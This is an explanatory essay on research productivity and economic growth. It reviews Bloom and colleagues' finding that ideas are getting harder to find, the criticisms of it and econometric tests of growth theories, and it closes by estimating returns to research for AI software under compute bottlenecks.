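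"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress differently in each case. For chips, it uses the number of transistors on a chip, which grew by about 35% a year. For crops, it compares yield per acre with research on seeds alone or on seeds and crop protection together. For medicine, it counts the years of life saved as deaths from a disease decline, and measures research by the number of publications or clinical trials on that disease. For publicly traded firms, it compares growth in sales, employment or stock-market value with the firm's own research spending. For the whole economy, it uses TFP.

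They then ask how much research productivity falls for each 1% of progress. This is β, which equals 1 − φ. With λ at 1,

β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth of technology

and returns to research, r = λ/β, are simply 1/β:

| Case | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Semiconductor industry, TFP | 1975–2011 | 5.6% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
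| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2% to 9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 4.4% to 7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.3% to 6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| US agriculture, TFP | 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Sales of publicly traded firms | Three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole US economy, TFP | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |

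The steeper declines for crops come from counting only seed research. Cotton's research productivity fell by 3.4% a year on that measure but rose by 1.3% a year once crop protection was included, making it the only exception to the pattern of decline.

The medical results vary widely with the choice of input. For all cancers together, with publications as the input, research productivity fell by only 0.6% a year, or a factor of 1.2 over three decades. For breast cancer, with clinical trials as the input, it fell by 10.1% a year, or a factor of 25. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per effective researcher fell by 3.5% a year. The paper gives no β for these cases because it measures their progress in years of life or numbers of drugs, not as a percentage.

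For the whole economy, research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

### Why chips and the whole economy look so different

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet r is about 15 times as high for chips because chips improved much faster. Each doubling of the number of transistors took only about 15% more researchers than the one before, but the industry went through more than 20 doublings in 43 years, so the number of researchers needed rose 18-fold. Each doubling of TFP takes about eight and a half times as much research as the last, but TFP has taken more than 40 years to double once.

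The value of λ doesn't affect this comparison. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, the estimate of β also halves, so their ratio, r, stays the same. When technology and research both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is 35% ÷ 6.8% for chips.

The unit of progress does matter. The same industry has an r of 5 if we count transistors and 2.5 if we use its TFP. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of its transistors, r would also be about 2.5. The figure for transistors therefore can't be compared directly with the figure for the whole economy, because a 1% rise in transistors per chip raises income by far less than a 1% rise in TFP.

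Falling research productivity also doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration. Even for chips, the most successful case, φ is about 0.8, so ideas are getting harder to find. But r for chips is far above the threshold of 1.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that this method can match any data perfectly, because it picks a new β for each industry and period. They have a point. Differences in units can explain some of the gap between 0.2 for chips and 7.2 for corn, but not the gap between corn and cotton, because progress in both is measured as yield per acre. The estimates describe how fast research productivity fell in each case, not a single constant that governs all discovery.

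### What counts as one idea

The most detailed criticism of the paper comes from outside academic economics. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that the answer depends on how an idea is defined. If an idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors a year at the end of the period as at the start.

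In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and his co-authors agree that ideas have no natural unit. They say they are asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, because exponential growth is what has raised living standards.

Both calculations can be right under the idea production function. Dividing a million-fold rise in new transistors by 18 times as many researchers gives a 64,000-fold rise per researcher, which is roughly a million to the power 0.8, so φ is about 0.8. Each researcher therefore adds more transistors a year than before, as Guzey and colleagues calculate, but a team of constant size still produces a falling growth rate, as Bloom and colleagues report. Growth theories disagree about whether φ reaches 1, and their reply is sufficient for that purpose. It defends the paper's title less well, and Guzey and colleagues are right that Bloom and colleagues told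 a business magazine that original and untapped ideas were getting more expensive to find.

Guzey and colleagues also object that the paper changes its unit of progress from case to case. It measures percentage growth for chips and crops, but years of life gained for medicine, because life expectancy has risen roughly in a straight line. If the unit is always chosen to fit the historical trend, measured progress is constant by construction, and measured research productivity falls whenever the number of researchers rises. They add that crop yields and American TFP have also grown linearly, at least since 1950, although the paper treats both as exponential.

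The reply is that linear progress strengthens the case for falling research productivity. If research must grow exponentially just to add the same number of bushels every year, sustaining percentage growth is even harder. This argument works for crops and TFP but is less convincing for medicine, because nothing in the growth models implies that life expectancy should grow exponentially. An extra year of life may also take more discoveries at 80 than at 50, since the risk of dying rises steeply with age. The medical cases do show that more papers and trials now go into each year of life saved, but they provide little evidence about φ.

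### Doubts about the data

TFP is a poor measure of innovation over short periods. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip grew 38-fold, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though its income per person had doubled. Guzey and colleagues argue that the statistics also leave out most of the value of free services such as search engines and Wikipedia. They conclude that economists should never use TFP to measure innovation.

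These examples are good reasons to distrust TFP over a decade or in a single country, but much weaker reasons to doubt a 41-fold decline over 70 years. If measured growth in the 2000s was about 1% a year, true growth would have had to be about 41% a year for mismeasurement to explain the whole decline, and nobody argues that it was. If mismeasurement hid half of recent growth, research productivity would still have fallen about 20-fold.

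Guzey and colleagues then try to make the decline in chips disappear, in four steps:

| Adjustment | Increase in researchers needed, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues' main estimate | 18-fold |
| Count only the semiconductor research of the firms involved | 8-fold |
| Assume half of that research now serves other uses, such as solar cells | 4-fold |
| Assume each researcher is a quarter as productive, because the best people now go into software | None |
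| Assume that older, more bureaucratic firms halve productivity again | Halved |

The step from 18 to 8 uses real data, and Bloom and colleagues report it themselves. The other three steps are guesses, as Guzey and colleagues acknowledge, and they consider it extremely unlikely that the required number of researchers really stayed constant. The exercise does show that the size of the decline is uncertain. An 8-fold increase would put r for chips at about 7 instead of 5, so a smaller decline would mean better prospects for chips designed by AI.

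Alston and Pardey (2022) object in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that Bloom and colleagues compare each year's progress with the same year's research, whereas agricultural research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises yields over many later years and may eventually wear out. A delay alone would not change the trend much. If research grows by 5% a year, the research of 20 years ago is always about 38% of today's, so dividing progress by the earlier figure makes measured research productivity higher in every year but leaves its rate of decline the same. Knowledge wearing out matters more. If pests adapt to each new variety of wheat, for example, part of the research only stops yields from falling, and the growth in yields understates how much researchers have discovered.

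### Whether the researchers have changed

Some of the measured decline may come from less able people entering research, as Ekerdt and Wu argue. If a field triples its workforce and each newcomer is half as productive as the original researchers, output per researcher falls by a third, even when good ideas are no harder to find.

Adjusting for wages should correct for this if pay is proportional to ability, but Guzey and colleagues doubt that it is. Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, the year he co-founded Apple. That was about 1.2 times the average pay of men with a four-year degree, but few people would say he was only 1.2 times as inventive. If pay varies less than ability, spending overstates how much research effort has grown.

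Ekerdt and Wu build this into a model of who chooses to become a researcher. As Fort and colleagues summarise it, research productivity falls while people are moving from production into research. It stops falling when the share of people in research stops rising, because the average ability of researchers then stops changing.

This explains much of the economy-wide decline but not all of it. If λ is 1, their r of about 3/5 corresponds to a β of about 1.7, compared with 3.1 in Bloom and colleagues' estimate, and ideas still get harder to find at that lower value. The decline in chips is harder to explain this way, since it would take something close to the fourfold drop in talent that Guzey and colleagues assumed.

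### Replacing products that have run out of ideas

Growth can be fully endogenous even if research productivity falls within every product, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues in which new products replace exhausted ones. They borrow a distinction from the economic historian Joel Mokyr between macro inventions, which open a new line, and micro inventions, which improve it. In long-distance communication, the telegraph, long-wave radio and shortwave radio each started a new run of small improvements. Lighting went from gas to incandescent bulbs to LEDs, and computing from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

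Aghion and colleagues accept the findings of Bloom and colleagues and agree that these contradict the second-wave models of the 1990s, but they deny that the findings settle the dispute about the long run. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* takes the same position.

Firm-level data are the weakest evidence against this model. Publicly traded firms with three decades of data are necessarily old, and in the model old firms are the ones that have run out of ideas. A sample of these survivors would show research productivity falling even if ideas were as easy to find as ever in the economy as a whole.

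The chip data are harder to explain this way. Between 1971, when Intel released its first processor, and 2014, the industry replaced its designs and manufacturing methods many times. If new products restore research productivity, these replacements should have helped, but keeping chip density growing at the same pace still took far more researchers. Aghion and colleagues can answer that all these designs and methods belong to one technology, the integrated circuit, and that research productivity recovers only when something replaces it. But then what the evidence shows depends on where one product ends and the next begins, which the model doesn't specify.

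Bloom and colleagues had anticipated the argument. They consider an extreme case in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from inventing new ones. The right measure is then research productivity for the whole economy, where they find the 41-fold decline. Bloom has also said in an interview that individual fields obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it.

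Aghion and colleagues can answer that product lines multiply with the population, which also lowers research productivity for the whole economy. But American research effort rose about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while the population grew only roughly two and a half times. If the number of product lines kept pace with the population, research per line rose about ninefold, and products should have improved much faster than they did. The answer works only if product lines multiplied far faster than people, or if the early figures missed a great deal of research, as Jones concedes they may have.

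### More patents, but less growth from everything else

In a paper first circulated in 2025, Fort and colleagues ask separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They measure ideas by patents, which they link to confidential Census records for every private American firm with employees from 1977 to 2021. Research spending in their data tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same pattern Bloom and colleagues found.

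But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose, as did citations by other firms and the number of "breakthrough" patents per dollar. Earlier studies had found that patents per researcher were falling. Fort and colleagues find the same decline among publicly traded firms, but those firms account for a shrinking share of American invention. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, as the share from information, management and professional services grew.

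They also find that patenting now rises more with research spending than it used to. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% got about 2.6% more patents, and by the mid-2010s it got about 4.8% more. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that relationship did not weaken. But the growth in sales per worker that patents don't account for declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues conclude that other forces are slowing growth. One possibility they raise is that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas.

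*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) points in a similar direction for American manufacturing. It reports that between 1976 and 2018 the effect of research on a firm's productivity rose sharply, but innovations also became obsolete faster. Firms have become better at finding useful ideas, and those ideas more often destroy the value of their rivals' technology, so a firm could find its own research increasingly worthwhile while the economy as a whole gained no more than before.

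How far this contradicts Bloom and colleagues again depends on φ. Patents per dollar measures new ideas per unit of research, whereas research productivity is growth per unit of research. Suppose research triples and each dollar yields 50% more patents, so firms get 4.5 times as many patents a year. If the total stock of patents has meanwhile grown ninefold, it is growing at half its old percentage rate, despite the extra research. Rising patents per dollar would then mean that φ is above 0, not that it is 1. Read this way, the result fits a semi-endogenous economy with a mild β, but not one with a φ of −2.

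Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas could be the ones getting harder to find. The steady link between patents and growth makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out. Their estimates are also correlations, and a firm may spend more on research because it has just seen a promising opportunity. Even so, the study is the best evidence so far that part of the economy-wide decline has nothing to do with ideas being scarce. If that is right, an economy with millions of AI researchers might produce many more inventions and still grow less than their number suggests.

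### Observations that would separate the two views

Clancy reviews the evidence in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and finds considerable agreement about what the data show. Evidence on chips and the main crops contradicts the claim that constant research on one product sustains constant percentage growth. The estimates of how fast research productivity falls, and the explanation for the economy-wide decline, are much less certain.

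The most direct test would be to examine a technology on which research effort stayed constant for decades. If it kept improving by the same percentage every year, φ would be 1 for that technology. Such cases are rare, because successful technologies attract more researchers. Clancy describes one, American corn between 1980 and 2008. Research effort was roughly constant, and yields rose by about the same amount each year, so the percentage growth rate fell. A gain of two bushels an acre is 2% when the yield is 100 bushels but only 1.3% when it is 150. Constant effort and constant absolute gains mean that φ is 0 and β is 1. This counts against the fully endogenous view within a single crop, but a β of 1 implies a much slower decline in research productivity than the β of 4.5 to 7.2 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for corn.

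Fast-moving technologies make the best tests, because the slowdown depends on how much progress has already happened. With constant research effort and a starting growth rate of g₀,

growth after t years = g₀ ÷ (1 + β·g₀·t)

If β is 0.2 and research effort stays constant, a technology that starts out growing by 35% a year, as chips did, slows to below 15% within 20 years, which would be easy to see. These numbers imply that if the chip industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, transistors per chip would have increased about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of the actual millionfold. With the same β, a technology that starts out growing by 1% a year slows only to 0.96% after 20 years, a change too small to detect. A few decades of steady progress in a slow industry is therefore very weak evidence for φ = 1.

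None of this would settle the argument with Aghion and colleagues, who expect progress within a product to slow down. Their model requires that new products keep starting at about the same fraction of average quality, and that inventing them doesn't take more and more researchers. In lighting, we could test this by comparing the first incandescent bulbs with the gas lamps of their day, and the first household LEDs with the bulbs they replaced, and counting how many researchers it took to develop each new product.

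## Statistical tests on countries and industries

Case studies can't show whether ideas are getting harder to find in the economy as a whole, because new products may make up for old ones that become harder to improve. National statistics cover all products, so economists have also tested the two views on those. The tests have refuted the original scale effect, the prediction that more researchers mean permanently faster growth, but have not settled whether φ is below 1 or equal to 1. Most tests before 2018 favour the second-wave models, but two later ones favour the semi-endogenous view.

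### Predictions that data can test

In a semi-endogenous economy, TFP follows research input in the long run:

log of TFP = constant + r × log of research input

The slope r is the returns to research. In second-wave models, TFP growth depends instead on research intensity, or research per product. Nobody has a count of all the products in an economy, so economists divide research by something that should grow at the same rate as the number of products, usually employment or GDP.

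Semi-endogenous and second-wave models both fit the data as long as research, employment and TFP all grow steadily, but their predictions differ when the growth of research changes. Suppose growth in the number of researchers slows from 4% to 2% a year, and the number of products keeps pace with the number of researchers. In a semi-endogenous economy, TFP growth eventually halves. In a second-wave economy, each product still has as many researchers as before, so it keeps improving at the same rate. Some economists also test a hybrid, in which φ is below 1 and the number of products grows, but more slowly than the population.

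Researcher numbers, employment and TFP all drift upwards, and two drifting series can look related when they are not. Economists therefore test for cointegration. Two series are cointegrated if each drifts but some fixed combination of them keeps returning to the same value. For example, wheat prices in two neighbouring towns may each drift a long way over 50 years, but whenever a gap opens between them, traders buy in the cheap town and sell in the expensive one until the gap closes.

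The semi-endogenous view requires the logs of TFP and research to be cointegrated, with slope r. The second-wave view requires the logs of research and employment (or GDP) to be cointegrated with a slope of 1, so that research intensity keeps returning to the same average.

Herzer (2020) explains in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models: a critical review of the literature and new evidence* that passing the second test does not count against the semi-endogenous view, because the share of people in research is also constant on a semi-endogenous balanced growth path. In semi-endogenous models, a temporary rise in that share also speeds up growth for a while, so a link between research intensity and TFP growth does not prove the second-wave view. The semi-endogenous view fails only if research keeps pace with the economy while TFP does not keep pace with research.

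### The original scale effect

Jones tested the first fully endogenous models in 1995 without using cointegration. In these models, a lasting change in certain variables permanently changes the growth rate. If growth shows no lasting change, either those variables have not changed much or something else has cancelled their effects. Theorists had proposed at least ten such variables, including investment, schooling and openness to trade, and in rich countries many of them had moved in the direction that should raise growth. Yet in 14 rich countries besides the United States, growth after 1950 either had no clear trend or fell. The decline was statistically clear in Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and probably happened because these countries had finished recovering from the war.

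The number of researchers provided the clearest evidence against the scale effect, and defenders of the second-wave models accept that it refutes the effect. The part of the dispute that concerned the 1990 models is over, although Steven Bond-Smith's 2019 survey of the theory is titled *The Decades-Long Dispute over Scale Effects in the Theory of Economic Growth*.

### Tests that favoured the second-wave models

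Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, used Jones's own method to challenge his theory. They used American data from 1950 to 2000 and counted researchers both in the United States alone and in the five largest rich economies together. Growth in the number of researchers fell by more than two-thirds over the period, while TFP growth fluctuated around an average of 1.4% a year with no trend. If ideas were getting harder to find, slower growth in research should have slowed TFP growth. Research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 on, close to the roughly constant share that steady growth requires in second-wave models.

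Their cointegration tests also favored the fully endogenous model. They found no stable relation between TFP and any of three measures of research input, while all seven of their measures of research intensity appeared to return to an average. They then fitted both models to the data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 and 1995, and forecast TFP from each of those years to 2000. The semi-endogenous model's average error was almost twice as large as the fully endogenous model's, because it kept predicting a slowdown while productivity growth was rising.

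This is less damaging than it looks, because both models tracked TFP only slightly better than a straight line did over the whole period. The best value of φ for the semi-endogenous model was −4.9 in one version of the exercise and 1 in another that required the fitted path to pass through the first and last observations. Data that fit such different values equally well contain very little information about φ. Ha and Howitt say that none of their tests is decisive.

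The sample also ends in 2000, during a productivity boom. American productivity growth slowed afterwards even though the share of workers in research kept rising, which second-wave models did not predict. But the slowdown is only weak evidence for a model that had been predicting one since 1980, because it came about two decades later.

Madsen (2008), in *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, extended the comparison to 21 rich countries from 1965 to 2004 and to 14 of them from 1900. Madsen measured research by spending and by patents, and used trademarks, GDP or employment to stand in for the number of products. Research kept pace with the number of products, but its link with TFP was weak. Higher research intensity went with faster TFP growth in most regressions, but faster growth in research generally did not.

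*Can Second-Generation Endogenous Growth Models Explain the Productivity Trends and Knowledge Production* (Ang and Madsen, 2009) reached the same conclusion for six Asian economies between 1953 and 2006. *An Empirical Note on R&D Growth Models with Regional Implications* (Saunoris and Payne, 2011) also reached it for the United States between 1960 and 2007. *The Dance of the Dynamics* (Ji and Seater, 2016), a paper on trade, cited several of these tests as strong support for the second-wave models and described semi-endogenous theory as empirically rejected.

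### Tests that reversed the verdict

*Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* (Kruse-Andersen, 2023) uses American data from 1953 to 2018 and a general model that contains the rival theories as special cases. It tests for a stable relation between productivity, research intensity and employment. Such a relation should exist if φ is below 1, because a larger workforce that devotes the same share of its people to research then ends up with a higher level of technology. The results count against the fully endogenous model and are compatible with several others, including the semi-endogenous one. They also suggest that easy discoveries are running out. A working-paper version, with data to 2014, forecast that growth in GDP per worker would eventually settle between zero and 1.1% a year.

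Herzer ran new tests on the United States and 19 other countries, mostly for 1981 to 2014, using the number of researchers and only years with actual figures. Research intensity, the share of workers in research, drifted upwards in every country and had no stable average to return to, while TFP growth did not drift upwards. TFP and the number of researchers were cointegrated. The estimated slope, which is r, was 0.37 for the United States, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues calculated for the whole economy, and about 0.16 for the other 19 countries.

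The two estimates measure different things. Herzer subtracted each year's average across the 19 countries before estimating the slope, to remove shocks that hit all countries at once. The lower estimate therefore measures how much a country gains when its research grows faster than the other countries' research. It leaves out the gains they shared from new ideas, which are most of what r should measure if ideas cross borders freely.

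### Industries

Industry data offer more variation than national data, but studies using them agree even less. Barcenilla-Visús, López-Pueyo and Sanaú-Villarroya (2014), in *Semi-endogenous versus fully endogenous growth theory*, studied ten manufacturing industries in six countries between 1979 and 2001. They reported strong support for the semi-endogenous view, though Herzer thinks some of their estimates have the wrong sign for any of the theories. Fedderke and Liu, in *Accounting for Productivity Growth*, found support for the second-wave models in South Africa's chemicals, machinery and transport equipment, and basic iron and steel industries, but not in its other manufacturing industries.

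The results depend a lot on the choice of variables. Herzer's review includes three papers that Venturini wrote or co-wrote on American manufacturing industries, all with data starting in 1975. One related new patents to the stock of past research and favoured the hybrid. Another explained growth in each industry's stock of patents and favoured the semi-endogenous view. The third related growth in output per worker to the share of workers in research and favoured the second-wave models.

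By Herzer's count, nine of the 17 earlier tests support the second-wave models, three support the hybrid, one supports the semi-endogenous view, one goes against it, and three fit no theory. Counting verdicts is a poor way to weigh these tests, however, because tests that share authors, data and methods are likely to share mistakes. Madsen wrote or co-wrote five of the nine that support the second-wave models, and two more come from Howitt and Peretto, who helped to invent the theory.

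### Why the results depend on the research measure

Research spending in the United States was a fairly steady share of GDP in the second half of the twentieth century, but the share of workers doing research roughly tripled. Tests that measure research by spending therefore tend to favour the second-wave models, and tests that count researchers the semi-endogenous view.

Part of the difference comes from the space race and the Cold War, which greatly raised government research spending in the 1950s and early 1960s. When Ha and Howitt repeated their analysis without space and defence research, civilian research rose steadily as a share of GDP, and the slowdown in researcher growth almost disappeared. They concede that these trends fit the semi-endogenous view better, although their forecasts and most of their cointegration tests still did not favour it.

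Ha and Howitt prefer to include defence research because much of the computer and aircraft industries grew out of it. That is a good reason to count some of it. But if a sizeable part had no civilian use, the research intensity that matters for TFP did rise, and growth should have risen with it if second-wave models are right.

Research spending also has to be adjusted for inflation. Most studies use a general price index, which overstates the growth of research when researchers' pay rises faster than other prices. Herzer found that neither theory passed the tests when research was measured as spending adjusted by the GDP price index.

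Many of the early figures are partly guesswork. Ang and Madsen had no Chinese research data for 1953 to 1959 or 1961 to 1977, and none for Singapore or Taiwan before 1971, so they interpolated the missing values. Ha and Howitt assumed that the ratio of researchers in France, Germany, Japan and Britain to those in America was the same in 1950 as in 1965. Interpolating between distant years can hide a real connection between research and TFP, making the semi-endogenous view look worse than it should.

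Patents avoid some of these problems but have a worse one, because they overpredict growth in output per worker. Herzer calculates that the American stock of patents grew by 2.8% a year between 1980 and 2014. If the stock of patents were the stock of ideas, this should have raised output per worker by 4.3% a year, but it grew by 1.6%.

In 2018 Neves and Sequeira published the largest meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, of how strongly past ideas help researchers find new ones. According to Herzer, the average φ for patents was a little below 1. We can learn only a limited amount from that average, partly because of how economists measure the stock of patents. They add up past patents, so when patenting grows steadily, the stock grows at the same rate as the yearly flow. Regressing the flow on the stock then tends to give a φ near 1, whether or not old ideas help researchers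 find new ones.

### Why slow adjustment makes the tests weak

Even perfect data might not settle the question, because a semi-endogenous economy adjusts so slowly. When technology is slightly above or below the level that its research can support, the gap closes each year by about

(1 − φ) × growth rate of technology

With φ at −2 and technology growing by 1% a year, the gap shrinks by 3% a year, so half of it remains after 23 years. With φ at 0, half remains after 69 years. Cointegration tests check whether the gap closes, and most use 30 to 60 years of data. If a test doesn't detect the gap closing, the relation may not exist, or the gap may close too slowly to detect in that time.

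The trend in growth is no easier to detect. Suppose r is one third, λ is 1, and growth in research falls permanently from 4% to 2% a year. TFP growth eventually falls from 1.33% to 0.67%, but after 20 years it has only fallen to 1%, a decline of about 0.17 percentage points per decade. Jones estimated the trend in American growth from more than a century of data on income per person, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.25 points per decade to a rise of 0.28. That range includes both a semi-endogenous slowdown of this size and no slowdown.

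The opposite mistake is also possible. If research grows by a steady 3% a year and TFP by a steady 1%, the log of TFP rises a third as fast as the log of research, whichever theory is true. A second-wave economy with a growing number of products might therefore also produce a slope of about one third over 34 years, like Herzer's estimate for the United States. The cointegration test is supposed to distinguish the two theories by checking whether TFP returns to the line relating it to research after a shock.

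TFP did return in Herzer's American data, but suspiciously fast, closing 34% of the gap every year. By the formula above, the idea production function could produce so fast a return only if φ were around −33. The business cycle is a more likely explanation, because measured TFP falls in recessions and recovers afterwards. Herzer treats the 34% as an estimate of 1 − φ, which gives a φ of 0.66 and a λ of 0.13, but these are not estimates of φ and λ in the idea production function. The slope of 0.37 does not depend on them.

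Published values of λ range from below 0.04 to above 1, partly because of the same confusion of units. Several studies regress the growth rate, rather than its logarithm, on the log of research. If growth is 1.5% a year and λ is 1, the coefficient is 0.015. A coefficient of 0.03 would therefore imply a λ of about 2, though it would suggest severe duplication among researchers if mistaken for λ.

The result of the test for whether research intensity returns to an average can depend on how many past years' changes the economist controls for. Herzer ran the test on the rising share of American workers in research from 1950 to 1993. It classified the share as returning to a stable average with one past year, the usual choice, but as drifting with four. Ha and Howitt used a similar rule for choosing the number of years, which may partly explain their seven successes.

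### Products and borders

A test can also wrongly reject a second-wave model if it uses a poor proxy for the number of products. If products multiply faster than workers, research per worker can rise while research per product stays the same. In a 2006 study of the United States, Laincz and Peretto used the number of business establishments instead, and found that research workers and establishments grew together between 1964 and 2001. This supports the second-wave view, although one of their tests could not rule out a drift in the ratio of research workers to establishments. Establishments are also an imperfect proxy, since one factory can make hundreds of products. Without an independent measure of the number of products, the theory is hard to refute, because its defenders can assume whatever number keeps research per product constant.

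Ideas cross borders, which makes both semi-endogenous and fully endogenous models hard to test on individual countries. South Korea's TFP grew quickly after the 1960s partly because Korean firms adopted foreign technology, so neither the number of Korean researchers nor the share of GDP spent on them measures the research behind that growth. Tests on countries that are catching up therefore measure how well those countries absorb foreign ideas more than they measure φ at the frontier. Using world research avoids this problem but leaves only a single time series to test.

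### A more powerful test

Cozzi writes that three decades of theory and evidence have not ruled out either semi-endogenous or fully endogenous growth. Another few decades of American TFP data would help only a little in telling them apart, so a better test needs a setting where growth adjusts faster or research changes more.

Fast-moving industries suit this test because gaps close sooner in them. Bloom and colleagues found a β of 0.2 and growth of 35% a year for computer chips. At those values, a gap closes by about 7% a year and halves in ten years. Forty years of chip data therefore cover four halvings, compared with fewer than two for the economy as a whole. To answer the objection from Aghion and colleagues, the test would have to follow many industries at once and include new ones as they appear.

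Sudden changes in research effort would help even more, provided their causes are unrelated to how promising the research is. The space programme is an example, since the government expanded it for political reasons and then cut it back. If a field's growth rate drops after such a cut but then holds steady, φ is 1 in that field, and if the rate keeps falling, φ is below 1. An economist could make the test stricter by publishing each theory's forecast before the data come in. Ha and Howitt made their forecasts only in retrospect.

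## Which regime AI research is in

AI software matters most for a self-sustaining acceleration, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI systems did all the research, and only the number of researchers mattered, progress would speed up whenever r was above 1. Most direct estimates of r for AI software lie between 1 and 2. But the data are thin, and the estimates support an acceleration only if research doesn't run short of computing power, which is disputed.

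### How to estimate r for software

The usual measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a program achieves with a given amount of computing power, or compute. If training a language model to a given standard takes a third as much compute as it did a year ago, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, so if both triple every year, r is 1.

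This shortcut works only on a steady path, because the idea production function implies that

yearly % change in software's growth rate = λ × growth of research input − (1 − φ) × growth of software

and the division gives r only when the left side is zero. Suppose r is 1, and software and research input have both been tripling every year, which is a continuous growth rate of 110%. A company then starts raising its research input tenfold a year, a growth rate of 230%. Software takes time to respond, so at first the division gives an r of 0.48, although ideas have not become any harder to find.

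Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho tested the shortcut on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second, as the shortcut does, gives an r of 2.4. A statistical model fitted to 255 measurements of the program's strength gave an r of 0.83. At that value, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency, far below the 55% observed. Part of the gain came from a sudden jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

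For four other kinds of software, Erdil and his co-authors had only one growth figure each:

| Software | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
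| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

They started from deliberately vague assumptions, under which r could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 37, and used the single figure to narrow that range. Only the interval for logic solvers is entirely above 1. For the two kinds of AI in the table, r could be above or below 1.

The intervals also assume that research input is measured correctly. For these four cases, the measure is the number of people who published papers on the subject, which leaves out the compute they used for experiments. If compute grew faster than the number of authors, research input grew faster than the figures show, and the estimate of r is too high. The estimate can also be too low, because a narrow count of specialists in a new field starts near zero and grows very quickly.

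Chan and colleagues report similar figures for three subfields of AI, citing work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill with central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. These estimates do not mean that φ is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that both the 2024 survey and a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put φ for software below 1, so a self-sustaining acceleration needs AI to supply ever more research input.

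### Whether researchers can make up for scarce compute

AI research takes both thinking and experiments. A lab with a million AI researchers but no more chips could design its experiments more carefully, or run small ones and extrapolate. But some ideas can only be tested in large, expensive experiments. How far extra thinking can replace extra experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimizes costs uses σ percent more compute per researcher. When σ is below 1, the scarcer of the two holds research back.

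The table shows how much faster software would improve if a lab added AI researchers but kept the same compute. It assumes that the two inputs start with equal weight and that λ is 1, and it leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

| σ | Twice as many researchers | Ten times as many | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No faster | No faster | No faster |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
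| 0.83 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.5 times | 4.6 times | No limit |

If σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling, so software alone can't keep accelerating unless φ is above 1. If σ is 1 and the weights are equal, r has to be above 2 for software progress to accelerate, because better software increases only half of research input. The familiar threshold of r above 1 applies only if σ is above 1.

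A ceiling on the speed of progress can still be very high. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that if σ is about 0.83, unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress roughly 30-fold, so ten years of progress at today's rate would take four months. If σ is 0.5, they would only double the speed. The post also quotes the research group Epoch AI, which knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other.

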